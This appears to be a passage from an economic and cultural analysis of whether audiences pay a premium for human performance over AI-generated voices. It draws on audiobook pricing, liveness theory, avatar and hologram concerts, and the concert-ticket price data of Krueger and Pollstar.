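Human narration of this novel would add about $2,900 to its cost, which is 29 cents a copy if it sells 10,000 copies and $5.80 if it sells 500. If listeners would pay an extra dollar for a human narrator, a publisher would earn more by hiring one for a book that sells 10,000 copies and using software for one that sells 500. A small premium for human narration could therefore keep well-known narrators busy, but even a fairly large one would not save work on books that few people buy. Many of those books would never have had a human narrator. Patrick's daughter had no audiobook until he tried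 ElevenLabs.

Even that extra dollar is hard to collect on Audible, because members usually spend one credit on a book whatever its list price. For a book with a virtual voice, Amazon, which owns Audible, multiplies the list price by the royalty rate and then by a factor that reflects what members paid. A higher list price can therefore earn the publisher more per credit, but the member pays nothing extra, so a preference for human narrators would show mainly in which books members choose.

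The listeners in Edison Research's audiobook test did not see a shop's label. Any large shop could easily run the missing experiment by offering the same book in labelled human and synthetic versions at the same price, then raising the price of the human version to see who switched.

### Rates and earnings

Union contracts provide the best argument that human voices can keep their price. Minimum rates are rising while AI spreads. Most commercial minimums rise by about 12% over three years, and video game minimums rise by about 26% between 2025 and late 2027, although some of the video game increase makes up for years on old terms. If a replica costs as much as a person, and using a synthetic performer leads to a penalty or arbitration, producers have little reason to replace people just to save on fees.

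These rules support pay whether or not listeners prefer human performers, so the pay they protect isn't evidence of a human premium. They also bind only the companies that have signed, and a minimum rate doesn't help an actor who gets no bookings. In the invented town described at the start, if a union contract covered only the expensive sessions, rates under it would hold steady or rise while total earnings fell.

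Evidence on what voice actors earn is much thinner than evidence on rates. Lisa Ristau closed her voice agency, Impressive Talent, which had worked for political advertisers, after pay rates fell and vendors delayed payments. Campaigns & Elections' *A Voice Talent Agency Shut Down. Its Owner Says AI Bears Blame* reports that her clients were also moving to AI voices, particularly for demos. Advertisers make these rough cuts before the final version and used to hire people to read them.

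Some employers advertise human voices, as iHeartMedia does with its "guaranteed human" stations. That promise has value because the audience hears the presenters. The public never hears demos, so even a strong listener preference for human voices could not have protected the actors who read them.

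## What scholars of liveness say about presence, tested on avatar concerts

Concert audiences can see who is performing, and they often pay a lot to be there when they could listen to the recording at home. Concerts therefore look like the best evidence that human performance will keep its value. But some shows now sell millions of tickets without the star in the building, and we can use them to study how much of a ticket price pays for the singer's presence. That question bears on a thirty-year dispute among scholars of performance.

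### Presence or convention

The performance scholar Peggy Phelan made the best-known case for presence in *Unmarked* (1993). "Performance's only life is in the present", Phelan wrote, arguing that a recording of a performance is not itself a performance. If a dancer repeats a piece the next night, that is a new performance, because the moment, the audience and the dancer's body have changed. Phelan was writing mainly about performance art, whose makers often wanted to leave nothing anyone could sell.

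In *notes on hope* (2024), Phelan observed that readers of *Unmarked* had let one paragraph stand in for the whole book. *Unmarked* is largely about the politics of who gets seen, and Phelan makes no predictions in it about ticket sales. The popular claim that audiences will always pay for a person in the room grew out of Phelan's argument.

Auslander, in *Liveness* (1999, third edition 2023), replied that "live" is a historical category. Before recording, nobody needed a word for performances that weren't recorded. *Live from Cyberspace* points out that the *Oxford English Dictionary* has no example of "live" in this sense before 1934, decades after the phonograph. Auslander attributes the term to radio, because people who played a record at home could see the machine, but radio listeners couldn't tell whether the musicians were in the studio or on a disc. Labels such as "human-made" have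 appeared for a similar reason.

The late arrival of the word "live" doesn't prove that live performance was new. Acoustic guitars existed before electric ones, though nobody called them acoustic. Auslander's better argument is that live events keep changing to resemble recorded media. Pop concerts re-create music videos, and fans in a stadium watch the match on a giant screen. At the 1991 Super Bowl, Whitney Houston sang the American national anthem in front of the crowd while the stadium heard a recording she had made earlier. Auslander treats that performance as both live and not live.

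Auslander also argues that much of the prestige of live events is social. Someone who was at Woodstock can talk about it for decades, even if they saw and heard little. The feeling of community at a concert comes from belonging to an audience, so in principle a screen could bring people together as well as a band.

In *Liveness in Modern Music* (2013), the musicologist Paul Sanden identifies several reasons listeners may feel that something is live: it is happening now, they share a place with the performers, they sense a body at work, things might go wrong, or performers and audience respond to each other. An event can have some of these qualities without the others. Even a record can give the sense of a body at work, as when Glenn Gould hums audibly over the piano.

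Auslander has since revised the theory for digital media. At first he thought digital technology feels live when it responds to people in real time, but in a 2012 essay he questioned this and gave the audience a larger role. A machine can present itself as live, but people have to accept it as live. They may accept it in one art and refuse it in another. In a 2005 interview, Auslander noted much less enthusiasm for virtual actors in the theatre than for virtual dancers.

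### What each view predicts

If presence is essential, a show without its performers should fail, or sell only at closer to cinema prices than concert prices. If liveness is a convention, audiences can learn to pay concert prices for other kinds of event.

A successful avatar concert would be strong evidence against the view that presence is essential, but a failed one would be only weak evidence against Auslander's view, because conventions take time to form and may never do so. Sanden's account is easier to test in detail, because it implies that a show can lose some kinds of liveness and keep others, and that audiences will complain when they lose a kind they care about.

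### ABBA Voyage

The Swedish group ABBA last performed in public in the early 1980s and reportedly refused $1 billion in 2000 for a 100-concert reunion tour. For *ABBA Voyage*, which opened in London in May 2022, the four members spent about five weeks singing and moving in motion-capture suits. Younger body doubles added to the movements, and visual-effects artists turned the results into life-size images of the group as they looked in the 1970s. The images appear on a huge screen in an arena built for the show. The project cost about £140 million.

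More than four million people had seen ABBA Voyage by September 2026, with tickets from £40.50 and booking open until June 2027, according to WhatsOnStage's *ABBA Voyage extends run as it prepares to celebrate fifth anniversary*. That averages nearly 18,000 people a week for more than four years. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that the show was making about $2 million a week, which at average attendance is roughly $110 a person, comparable to the price of a concert ticket.

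The prediction that such a show must fail is wrong, at least for ABBA, but presence may still be worth a great deal. Promoters offered the group $10 million a concert to reunite, while *ABBA Voyage* makes less than $300,000 a performance if it plays seven times a week. The comparison is crude, since a reunion would have filled far larger venues and nobody knows whether the promoters would have got their money back. But it suggests that people who knew the business valued the four singers themselves far above their images.

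The show also keeps a lot of human performance. A ten-piece band plays live beside the screen, and for one song, "Does Your Mother Know", the images disappear and the band's singers take over. The voices on the other songs are ABBA's. Denby (2026), in *Is ABBA Voyage suitable for children?*, describes the show as popular with hen parties and girls' nights out. The audience comes partly to dance with friends, and people at a hen party probably don't think much about whether ABBA are in the room.

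### Holograms and a singer who never lived

Promoters staged performances by images of dead musicians before ABBA's avatar concerts. The rapper Tupac Shakur, who died in 1996, appeared to perform at the Coachella festival in 2012. Such images, which people call holograms, are flat pictures on a screen or a transparent surface that look solid from the right angle. Festivalgoers had bought their tickets for other reasons, so Tupac's appearance isn't evidence of what people would pay to see one.

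The tours that followed are better evidence. Roy Orbison's image toured from 2018 with a live orchestra, and Whitney Houston's from 2020 with a live band and dancers. Former bandmates of Frank Zappa and of the metal singer Ronnie James Dio played beside images of the two men. Promoters have released few sales figures, but none of these shows ran nearly as long as *ABBA Voyage*. A planned Amy Winehouse tour stalled in 2019 before its first date, and the company behind it cited "unique challenges and sensitivities".

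Someone who believes in presence could read this as failure, but the hologram tours also had much smaller budgets, and their stars could not take part or consent. ABBA's members made their own show, so fans can reasonably feel that the group wanted them to come. The shows differ in too many ways to say which difference mattered most.

Hatsune Miku is a more radical case because there was never a human star to be absent. The Japanese company Crypton Future Media released Miku in 2007 as singing software with a cartoon character on the box. Users enter a melody and lyrics, and the program sings them with sounds sampled from the voice actress Saki Fujita. Fans wrote thousands of songs for it. Miku's image has since appeared in concert around the world with live bands, before crowds who wave glow sticks in time, and it opened for Lady Gaga in 2014.

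Miku's audiences have always known that nobody is singing, yet they buy concert tickets. In 2024 many complained about a North American tour, and some asked for refunds, because the organisers had put Miku on an ordinary LED screen instead of the transparent one that made the character seem to stand among the musicians. These fans wanted the character to share their space, without needing a human body on stage. Their complaints fit Sanden's account well and are hard to explain if only human presence counts.

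Visitors to *Elvis Evolution*, which opened in London in 2025, had a similar grievance. Some had paid up to about £300 expecting a lifelike digital Elvis, and complained when they got mostly old footage and live actors instead.

### Paid livestreams

A livestream audience watches the performers without being in the same room. In June 2020, with concert halls shut by the pandemic, the Korean group BTS sold an online concert that about 756,000 people watched at once, for estimated sales of $20 million, or about $26 per viewer. A second online event that October drew about 993,000 viewers and an estimated $44 million, or about $44 per viewer. In 2019 the group had sold about 976,000 stadium tickets for $117 million, or about $119 each.

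The same seven singers performed in real time in the stadium and on the stream, so most of the value of a BTS ticket seems to depend on being there. If anything, the price gap understates that value, because fans in 2020 had no concerts to go to and several people could watch on one stream ticket. But lower demand isn't the only possible reason the stream was cheaper. Unlike a stadium, a stream has no seat limit, so the group could earn more by selling cheap tickets to a million people.

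The stadium crowd is also part of the difference. BTS fans sing along and wave lights that change colour together, and a fan at home gets little of that. The price gap therefore combines the value of being near the singers with that of being near 50,000 other fans.

### A film at the Sphere

The Sphere, a Las Vegas venue with a screen that wraps over and around the audience, shows films by day and hosts concerts on some nights. Its version of *The Wizard of Oz*, the 1939 Judy Garland musical, opened on August 28, 2025. By mid-June 2026 it had sold over three million tickets for more than $400 million, according to Sphere Entertainment (2026), which runs the venue. That is about $133 a ticket for a film people can watch at home for a few dollars.

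Engineers used generative AI to extend the old frames to fit the screen and to fill in parts of performances that the original camera cut off. The company has also added animatronic flying monkeys, themed scents and fireworks, but the singing is still Garland's own.

The Sphere showed *Oz* 209 times in the first quarter of 2026. In the same quarter a year earlier, it showed *Postcard from Earth*, a film made for the venue, 200 times. The venue's film revenue rose by $81.7 million between the two quarters, or about $390,000 per showing of *Oz*. Sphere Entertainment attributes the increase mainly to higher revenue per show. Both films played in the same building without live performers. *Oz* most likely earned more because audiences already loved it, though the new effects and a larger marketing campaign must have helped.

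U2 opened the venue in 2023 with 40 live concerts that sold about 663,000 tickets for $244.5 million. The average ticket was about $369, nearly three times the price of *Oz*. Human performance certainly doesn't explain the whole gap. *Oz* often runs several times a day, so U2's tickets were much scarcer, and scarcity alone can raise what people will pay. Fans also came to hear U2's songs, and a concert and a film are different kinds of entertainment.

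U2 earned far more per ticket, but the film has taken more in total. Lind reported in November 2026 that concerts earn the venue good money, but films can be shown far more often. A venue owner who cares about annual income could charge a large premium per seat for human performers and still give most of the calendar to a recording.

### AI acts on stage

On September 11, 2026, an AI singer called Yuri performed on stage for the first time, before about 1,000 people at a technology conference in Shanghai. Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, rented a screen 101 metres wide and 22 metres high, according to a report on Hangzhou's city news site. The producer, Zhang Youhong, insisted that the audience must not feel they had come to watch a screen. So the organisers surrounded Yuri with human performers, including a well-known folk duo, a player of the suona (a loud Chinese reed instrument)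 and a children's choir. The reporter found the song with the children the most moving part of the night.

An android version of Yuri blinked and sang slightly out of time with the sound. During the song "NOT HUMAN", one of three dancing robots stood still until it walked off by itself. People first wondered whether it was waiting to do a big move, then laughed, as the script had invited them to do at any mistakes. In Sanden's terms, the breakdowns made the show more live, because a video cannot go wrong in front of an audience.

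People online still asked whether the crowd was watching a music video or a piece of performance art, according to a Chinese technology news report. The report also mentions complaints that tickets were hard to get. But it gives no price, and the hour-long show was part of a conference and had no fixed seats. The show demonstrates that 1,000 curious people in a city full of technology workers will turn up once for an AI singer.

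American AI acts also have to decide what to put on stage. At the first AI Music Awards, held in Los Angeles that November, they mostly put people there. Lawrence (2026), in *Xania Monet Wins Four at the First AI Music Awards*, describes how Olivia B. Moore, whose AI song had just won a prize, recited a poem and spoke over the track while a dancer performed, without singing or miming the song. Moore then handed out handwritten love notes. In another act, a person played the AI artist Aries Ivory while Eric Bellinger, the R&B singer behind the project, sang live. A third act showed its AI singer on the back screens while the man behind it sang a reprise in person.

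These artists had a strong incentive to show that an AI act can hold an audience's attention alone, but they still put people on stage. Their choice is better evidence of what performers think audiences want than of what audiences will pay for, since most people in the room worked in the industry.

### What was still human

| Show | Performing at the time | People behind the star |
|---|---|---|
| *ABBA Voyage* | Ten-piece band | The four singers, who recorded the songs and supplied the movements |
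| Hologram tours | Band or orchestra | A dead singer, and often a body double |
| Hatsune Miku | Band | The voice actress Saki Fujita and the fans who write the songs |
| BTS online | All seven singers, elsewhere | The singers themselves |
| *Oz* at the Sphere | Nobody | Judy Garland and the rest of the 1939 cast |
| Yuri | Folk duo, choir, suona player | A team of fewer than ten creators |

Most of these shows had human musicians present, but usually not the star. All except the livestreams had a crowd, and every show with reliable sales figures used a famous person's voice or face. No one has yet sold millions of tickets to hear an unknown synthetic singer. Miku is the closest case, and fans had written songs for Miku for years before the concerts grew large.

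The evidence therefore counts against a strong version of the presence argument, because audiences will pay $100 or more for a show without the star. But it doesn't show that they are indifferent to people, since they were paying for a shared event and a connection to artists they already knew. Phelan could fairly reply that *ABBA Voyage* is a very good recording with a band, and that strong ticket sales don't make it a performance by ABBA.

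Ticket prices are a poor measure of the human premium because they cover the crowd, the songs, the spectacle and the star's fame as well as the singing. Nearly all the voices in these shows were recordings of humans, so even a perfect comparison between ABBA in person and ABBA on screen would measure the value of the singers' presence, not the difference between human and AI singing.

Avatar shows could help backing musicians more than AI recordings do. The British startup Unit1 has raised $20 million to put photorealistic avatars of real artists into existing venues, with live players beside them, according to Hypebot's *What Is an Avatar Concert?* (2026). One production could run in several countries at once, and each show would need its own band. But the shows would also compete with touring singers for theatres and dates.

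Unit1's plans could also provide a cleaner test of presence. In its pilot, the Scottish singer KT Tunstall re-enacted a performance from about 20 years earlier for motion-capture cameras. If a living singer like Tunstall toured in person and sent a digital double to similar theatres with the same songs and band, the difference in ticket prices would come close to the value of having the singer in the room. To measure the human premium, a promoter would have to put an unknown singer in one theatre and an equally unknown AI voice in the other.

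## Whether demand for concerts shows a premium for human performance

No promoter has tried that comparison, so people who expect a human premium tend to point to record ticket sales across the concert trade. Live Nation, the world's largest concert promoter and the owner of Ticketmaster, took in $10.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 19% more than a year earlier, and 61 million people attended its shows. *Driven By Global Growth, Live Nation Posts $10.1B In Q3 Revenue* (Lind, 2026) reports that the company had sold 170 million tickets for the year by the end of October, up 13%. Michael Rapino, its chief executive, explained the growth by telling investors that in a world full of AI-generated content, "the one thing that can't be replicated is being there".

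Rapino has a commercial interest in persuading investors that AI can't hurt the concert business, but people outside the trade draw the same conclusion. Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026), in *AI doesn't end scarcity. It relocates it*, cite Live Nation's 2025 results of 159 million fans and more than $25 billion in revenue. They argue that as machine-made output became almost free, the price of attending in person "kept climbing". If AI caused that increase, ticket prices should have risen faster once generative audio became common.

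### Prices before and after generative audio

The trade magazine Pollstar collects box-office figures for the year's 100 highest-grossing tours worldwide. The table uses averages and percentage changes from Pollstar (2025). The last column adjusts the price for US inflation, which is only a rough guide because many of the shows were in other countries.

| Year | Tickets sold | Average price | Price in 2025 dollars |
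|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 58 million | $96 | $121 |
| 2022 | 59 million | $106 | $117 |
| 2023 | 70 million | $130 | $138 |
| 2024 | 70 million | $136 | $140 |
| 2025 | 67 million | $133 | $133 |

Almost all of the increase came in 2023, but Suno did not open its song generator to the general public until that December. Over the next two years, AI tracks grew to more than 40% of new releases on Spotify while ticket prices rose more slowly than inflation, the opposite of what Candelon and colleagues' argument predicts.

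Their claim does hold for stadiums, where the average ticket rose from $183 in 2024 to $216 in 2025. But *Mid-Year Business Analysis* (Allen and Gensler, 2026) puts the average for the top 100 tours at $119.92 in the first half of Pollstar's 2026 year, slightly below the same period of 2025. Fortune (2026) reports a rise in the average from $115 in 2025 to $144 in 2026. The two sources may cover different shows, but Pollstar's box-office reports contain no increase of that size among the biggest tours.

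Crowds have grown in 2026, mainly because promoters are putting on more shows in more places. Over half a year, the top 100 tours sold 12.8% more tickets but played 18.2% more shows, so the average show sold slightly fewer tickets. In North America their total takings rose by just 0.1%. Live Nation's international attendance rose 29% in the third quarter and supplied 60% of its growth in fans. Its South American attendance was about five times as high as a year earlier, helped by the Rock in Rio festival, according to Hypebot's *Live Nation Posts Record Q3 2026 Despite Ongoing Lawsuits* (2026). The same figures imply that its US attendance still grew by a healthy 12% or so. Some of the growth in South America, though, probably came from fans who had wanted for years to see a favourite singer for the first time.

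Some tours did badly. Several acts cancelled dates in the spring, and people began to talk of "blue dot fever", after the blue dots that mark unsold seats on Ticketmaster's maps. Only the Pussycat Dolls publicly blamed poor sales. Allen and Gensler think the panic was exaggerated at the top of the business, and Live Nation reported in July that cancellations were at their usual level. A general demand for human performance would presumably have helped the weak tours as well as successful ones like Lady Gaga's, which grossed $209 million.

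### The string quartet

Even a long, steady rise in ticket prices would not prove that people value human performers more. The economists William Baumol and William Bowen explained why in a 1960s study of the performing arts. A Beethoven string quartet takes four players about half an hour, just as it did when Beethoven wrote it. Playing it in fifteen minutes, or with two players, would not make the musicians more productive.

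Suppose a worker in a shirt factory earns $20 an hour and makes ten shirts in that time, so each shirt costs $2 in labour. The players in a quartet also earn $20 an hour, and a concert takes 40 hours of their combined time, including rehearsals. The concert therefore costs $800 in labour, or $4 a ticket if 200 people come. New machines then let the factory worker make 20 shirts an hour, and competition between employers pushes the wage up to $40. A shirt still costs $2 in labour, but the quartet must also pay $40 an hour or lose its players to better-paid work, so the labour cost per ticket rises to $8.

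The price of a ticket can double without people liking string quartets any more than before. If wages double too, an hour's wages still buys five tickets, so people can afford as many concerts as before. This is Baumol's cost disease, and it would work the same way if AI made most goods cheaper and wages rose. It depends on musicians being able to leave for better-paid jobs. If AI took over those jobs too, promoters would not need to raise fees to keep musicians.

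The cost disease affects pop concerts less than string quartets, because a band with amplifiers can play to 56,000 people, the average crowd at a stadium show in Pollstar's 2025 figures. A comparison with other live events is more telling. If the cost disease were the main cause of expensive concerts, theatre and sports tickets should have risen in price about as fast, because actors and footballers can't work faster either. The Princeton economist Alan Krueger found that concert prices tracked cinema, theatre and sports ticket prices until 1997, then rose faster.

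### When recordings lost their value

Krueger built the best long series of concert prices from Pollstar's records of more than 800,000 performances. *The Economics of the International Live Music Business* (Krueger, 2018) reports growth in the median price over five-year periods.

| Period | Median concert price | Consumer prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1981–86 | 39% | 21% |
| 1986–91 | 29% | 22% |
| 1991–96 | 15% | 13% |
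| 1996–2001 | 45% | 12% |
| 2001–06 | 18% | 14% |
| 2006–11 | 12% | 12% |
| 2011–16 | 15% | 7% |

Over the 35 years, the median ticket price rose to about 4.5 times its starting level, while consumer prices rose to about 2.6 times theirs. People had been paying more and more for live music for decades before generative audio became known. The jump in the late 1990s was by far the largest relative to inflation, and it is the one Krueger tried hardest to explain.

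*The Economics of Real Superstars* (Krueger, 2005) considers five causes of rising concert prices, including the cost disease and growing concentration among promoters, and tentatively settles on the falling value of recordings. Suppose a band can sell 1,000 tickets at $30 or 800 tickets at $40. The higher price brings in more from tickets, $32,000 against $30,000. But if each person in the audience also buys albums that earn the band $15, the lower price brings in more overall, $45,000 against $44,000. Once fans can copy the albums for free, the band has no reason to keep tickets cheap and charges $40. The ticket price has risen by a third, though no fan values the concert more than before.

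In this example attendance falls when the price rises, which is what happened. Between 2000 and 2003, pop stars' annual ticket sales fell from about 30 million to 22 million, and in the last of those years promoters failed to sell one seat in four, according to *The End of Music?* in The Wilson Quarterly, which summarises a paper by Krueger and Marie Connolly. If fans had suddenly become keener on live performance, prices and attendance should have risen together.

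Krueger also compared genres, because he thought rock and pop fans pirated more music than jazz and blues fans did. Over the years he studied, rock and pop ticket prices rose 74% and jazz and blues prices rose 23.4%, according to Princeton University's *Economist Alan Krueger examines pricing of concert tickets* (2002). The comparison is clever, but it is weak evidence that piracy raised ticket prices, because rock also has more superstars and its fans might have been getting richer faster. Concert prices also took off in 1997, two years before Napster, the first popular file-sharing service, appeared. People were already copying CDs before Napster, though probably not enough to explain the increases in those two years.

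The same mechanism could in theory raise ticket prices again if AI songs reduced streaming royalties, and many people would mistake the increase for a premium on human performance. But streaming royalties are already too small to affect how bands set ticket prices. At half a cent a play, a fan who plays a band's songs 200 times after a concert brings in one dollar, which the band has to share with its label.

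### Whether AI songs would advertise concerts

Free copies of a band's songs can also sell tickets by reaching people who would never have bought the album. Mortimer, Nosko and Sorensen (2012), in *Supply responses to digital distribution*, studied this effect using data on album sales and concerts from 1995 to 2004. File sharing cut album sales, but it seems to have raised demand for concerts by smaller artists, probably because more people heard of them. It made hardly any difference to the concert revenue of big stars, who were already well known.

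The Technology Policy Institute's *Research Roundup* calls these conclusions somewhat shaky because Mortimer and colleagues had little data on who was sharing files and had to infer the effect statistically. Many other things also changed after 1999. Still, the difference between small and large artists is what you would expect if free music works as advertising, and it is harder to explain by factors like the state of the economy.

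Cheap AI music may not help live musicians the way piracy did. Someone who liked a pirated song could look up the band and go to see them, but a song generated from a text prompt usually promotes an act that doesn't tour. Listeners also seem less loyal to AI acts.

An optimist could argue that AI songs might lead people to seek out human performers. Adrian Younge's ensemble has added an AI-generated song to its touring set, so an AI hit can give a live band material. Musicians can also use AI to make a decent recording for very little money and then tour with it. For these musicians, the comparison with file sharing is fair because the recording carries the name of someone who can perform live.

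AI music would most likely harm concerts by reducing how often listeners discover new artists. If listeners spend a tenth of their time on AI songs instead of unfamiliar human bands, those bands lose some of the chance listeners who later buy tickets. Almost all of the loss would fall on the smaller artists whom file sharing helped, and famous singers would lose little. The loss must be tiny now, because AI tracks get well under 1% of genuine listening on the big services, and much of that is background music of a kind that never sold concert tickets. The loss would matter a good deal if that share reached 10% or 20%.

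Someone could test this with data that Pollstar and the streaming services already hold. The test would check whether ticket sales for small acts diverge from 2023 onwards between genres with many AI songs and genres with few.

### Other reasons for the boom

Today's concert prices and crowds have several more ordinary explanations than a human premium. The oldest is rising incomes. The San Juan Daily Star reports that the Swedish soprano Jenny Lind's American tour in the 1850s took more than $700,000 over 95 concerts. Consumer prices were then about a fortieth of today's, so she was bringing in nearly $300,000 a night in modern money. Americans are vastly richer now, and Imas's argument about what people do with extra income implies that some of it would go on concerts. Rising incomes can help to explain the climb since 1981, but they rise too slowly to explain why the top 100 tours took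 46% more in 2023 than in 2022.

The end of the pandemic can explain the pattern in Pollstar's concert figures. Fans had missed two years of concerts, many had savings, and artists were keen to tour again. These conditions would produce a one-off jump followed by a plateau, which is very close to what Pollstar recorded.

Ticket resale complicates all of these price series. Promoters often charge less than fans are willing to pay, partly because musicians like a full house and don't want to look greedy. Scalpers buy these tickets and keep the difference. In Krueger's slides, the average ticket cost $81 from the original seller and $122 on the resale market. If a promoter starts charging $122, the official price rises by half even though fans' willingness to pay hasn't changed. Resale prices are therefore a better measure of willingness to pay. In 2026 concert resale has declined while sports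 resale has grown. Live Nation attributes this to its measures against scalpers, but weaker excess demand for concerts would produce the same pattern.

Market power could also have raised ticket prices. On April 15, 2026, a federal jury in New York found that Ticketmaster had illegally monopolised ticketing for major concert venues, and that Live Nation had done the same with large amphitheatres. The jury put Ticketmaster's average overcharge at major venues at $1.72 a ticket, according to Houghton (2026), in *Live Nation Legal Tracker*. That is small compared with the $36 rise in the average top-100 ticket price between 2019 and 2025, but a dominant promoter could also raise the underlying price, which the $1.72 would not capture.

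The states that won the case want the judge to split Ticketmaster from Live Nation, and a trial on remedies could begin in February 2027. If the companies separate and prices fall, we will learn how much of a ticket price was monopoly profit. Live Nation plans to appeal, so an answer is unlikely before 2028.

None of these explanations excludes a human premium, and several could be true at once. A comparison with sport gives the premium some support. Live Nation (2026) reported that in 2025 Ticketmaster sold 4% more concert tickets and 2% fewer tickets for sport and other events, so people were not simply going out more. However, Live Nation was expanding its own concert business at the time and doesn't own the sports teams, which could explain part of the difference.

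Krueger's comparison of genres is probably the best model for a sharper test. If AI music makes people value human performers more, then among acts of similar size and fame, resale prices should have risen fastest since 2024 in the genres where AI songs are most common. It would also help to ask ticket buyers how much AI music they think they hear, because a person who has never noticed any can't be reacting to it.

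Even a good result would measure more than the premium for human performance, because concertgoers also pay for the crowd and the occasion, which avatar concerts sell without the star present.

### Who gets the money

Whatever causes the demand, most of the money goes to a few performers. In Krueger's figures, the top 1% of artists took 40% of the world's concert revenue in 1987 and 60% in 2017. The share of the bottom 95% fell from 25% to 15%, so total revenue had to grow by two thirds to keep their revenue level. Pollstar's coverage improved over those years, and adding thousands of little-known acts to the records would by itself make the top 1%'s share look larger. Conversable Economist (2013) reports an earlier talk in which Krueger said the top 1% had more than doubled its share in 30 years. The exact numbers are uncertain, but the top 1%'s share rose in both accounts.

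Krueger explained the concentration with the economist Sherwin Rosen's 1981 theory. People facing heart surgery will pay much more for the best surgeon than for the second best, and many music fans feel similarly about singers. A surgeon can operate on only one patient at a time, but a singer with a sound system can perform for a whole stadium, so a small lead in popularity turns into a much larger lead in income. Beyoncé's 2025 tour grossed $407.6 million in nine stadiums.

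Recent growth has also gone to the largest shows. Stadium shows accounted for more than half of Live Nation's growth in fans in the third quarter of 2026 (Johansen, 2026, *What Live Nation Entertainment (LYV) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*). In Pollstar's 2025 figures, the average stadium show grossed $7.11 million, 19% more than the year before. The average show in venues with 750 seats or fewer grossed $10,627, which was 5.3% less than in 2024 and 18.6% less than three years earlier, or about a quarter less after inflation. Some of that fall could come from more small shows reporting their figures, but Allen and Gensler also found venue owners struggling to cover their costs and artists who had given up touring because they couldn't make a profit.

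Promoting concerts is not very profitable, even for Live Nation. Its concert division took in $20.9 billion in 2025 and kept 3.3% of that as adjusted operating income, a measure of profit that leaves out certain costs. Its ticketing division kept 37% of its revenue, and sponsorship kept 64%. The company spent nearly $15 billion on artists and shows, so performers receive a large part of what fans pay, but Live Nation doesn't break that sum down by artist.

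The best figures on ordinary musicians come from a 2018 survey of 1,227 American musicians, which predates the pandemic. Among those who earned anything from live performance, the median annual income from performing was $10,000 for jazz, blues or country musicians, $7,000 for pop and folk musicians, and $5,000 for classical musicians. About 62% of the sample were clients of MusiCares, a charity that helps musicians in difficulty, so the survey probably understates what a typical professional earns. But even twice these amounts would not be enough to live on.

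Live performance provided about half of the musical income of the blues, country and rock musicians in that survey, and about a quarter for classical musicians. The rest came from other work, some of which AI can now do. For example, if a guitarist earns $8,000 a year from gigs and $8,000 from recording sessions and other jobs, and AI takes a quarter of the other work, the guitarist needs to earn 25% more from gigs to make up the loss. Most of those gigs are in the small venues where takings have been falling.
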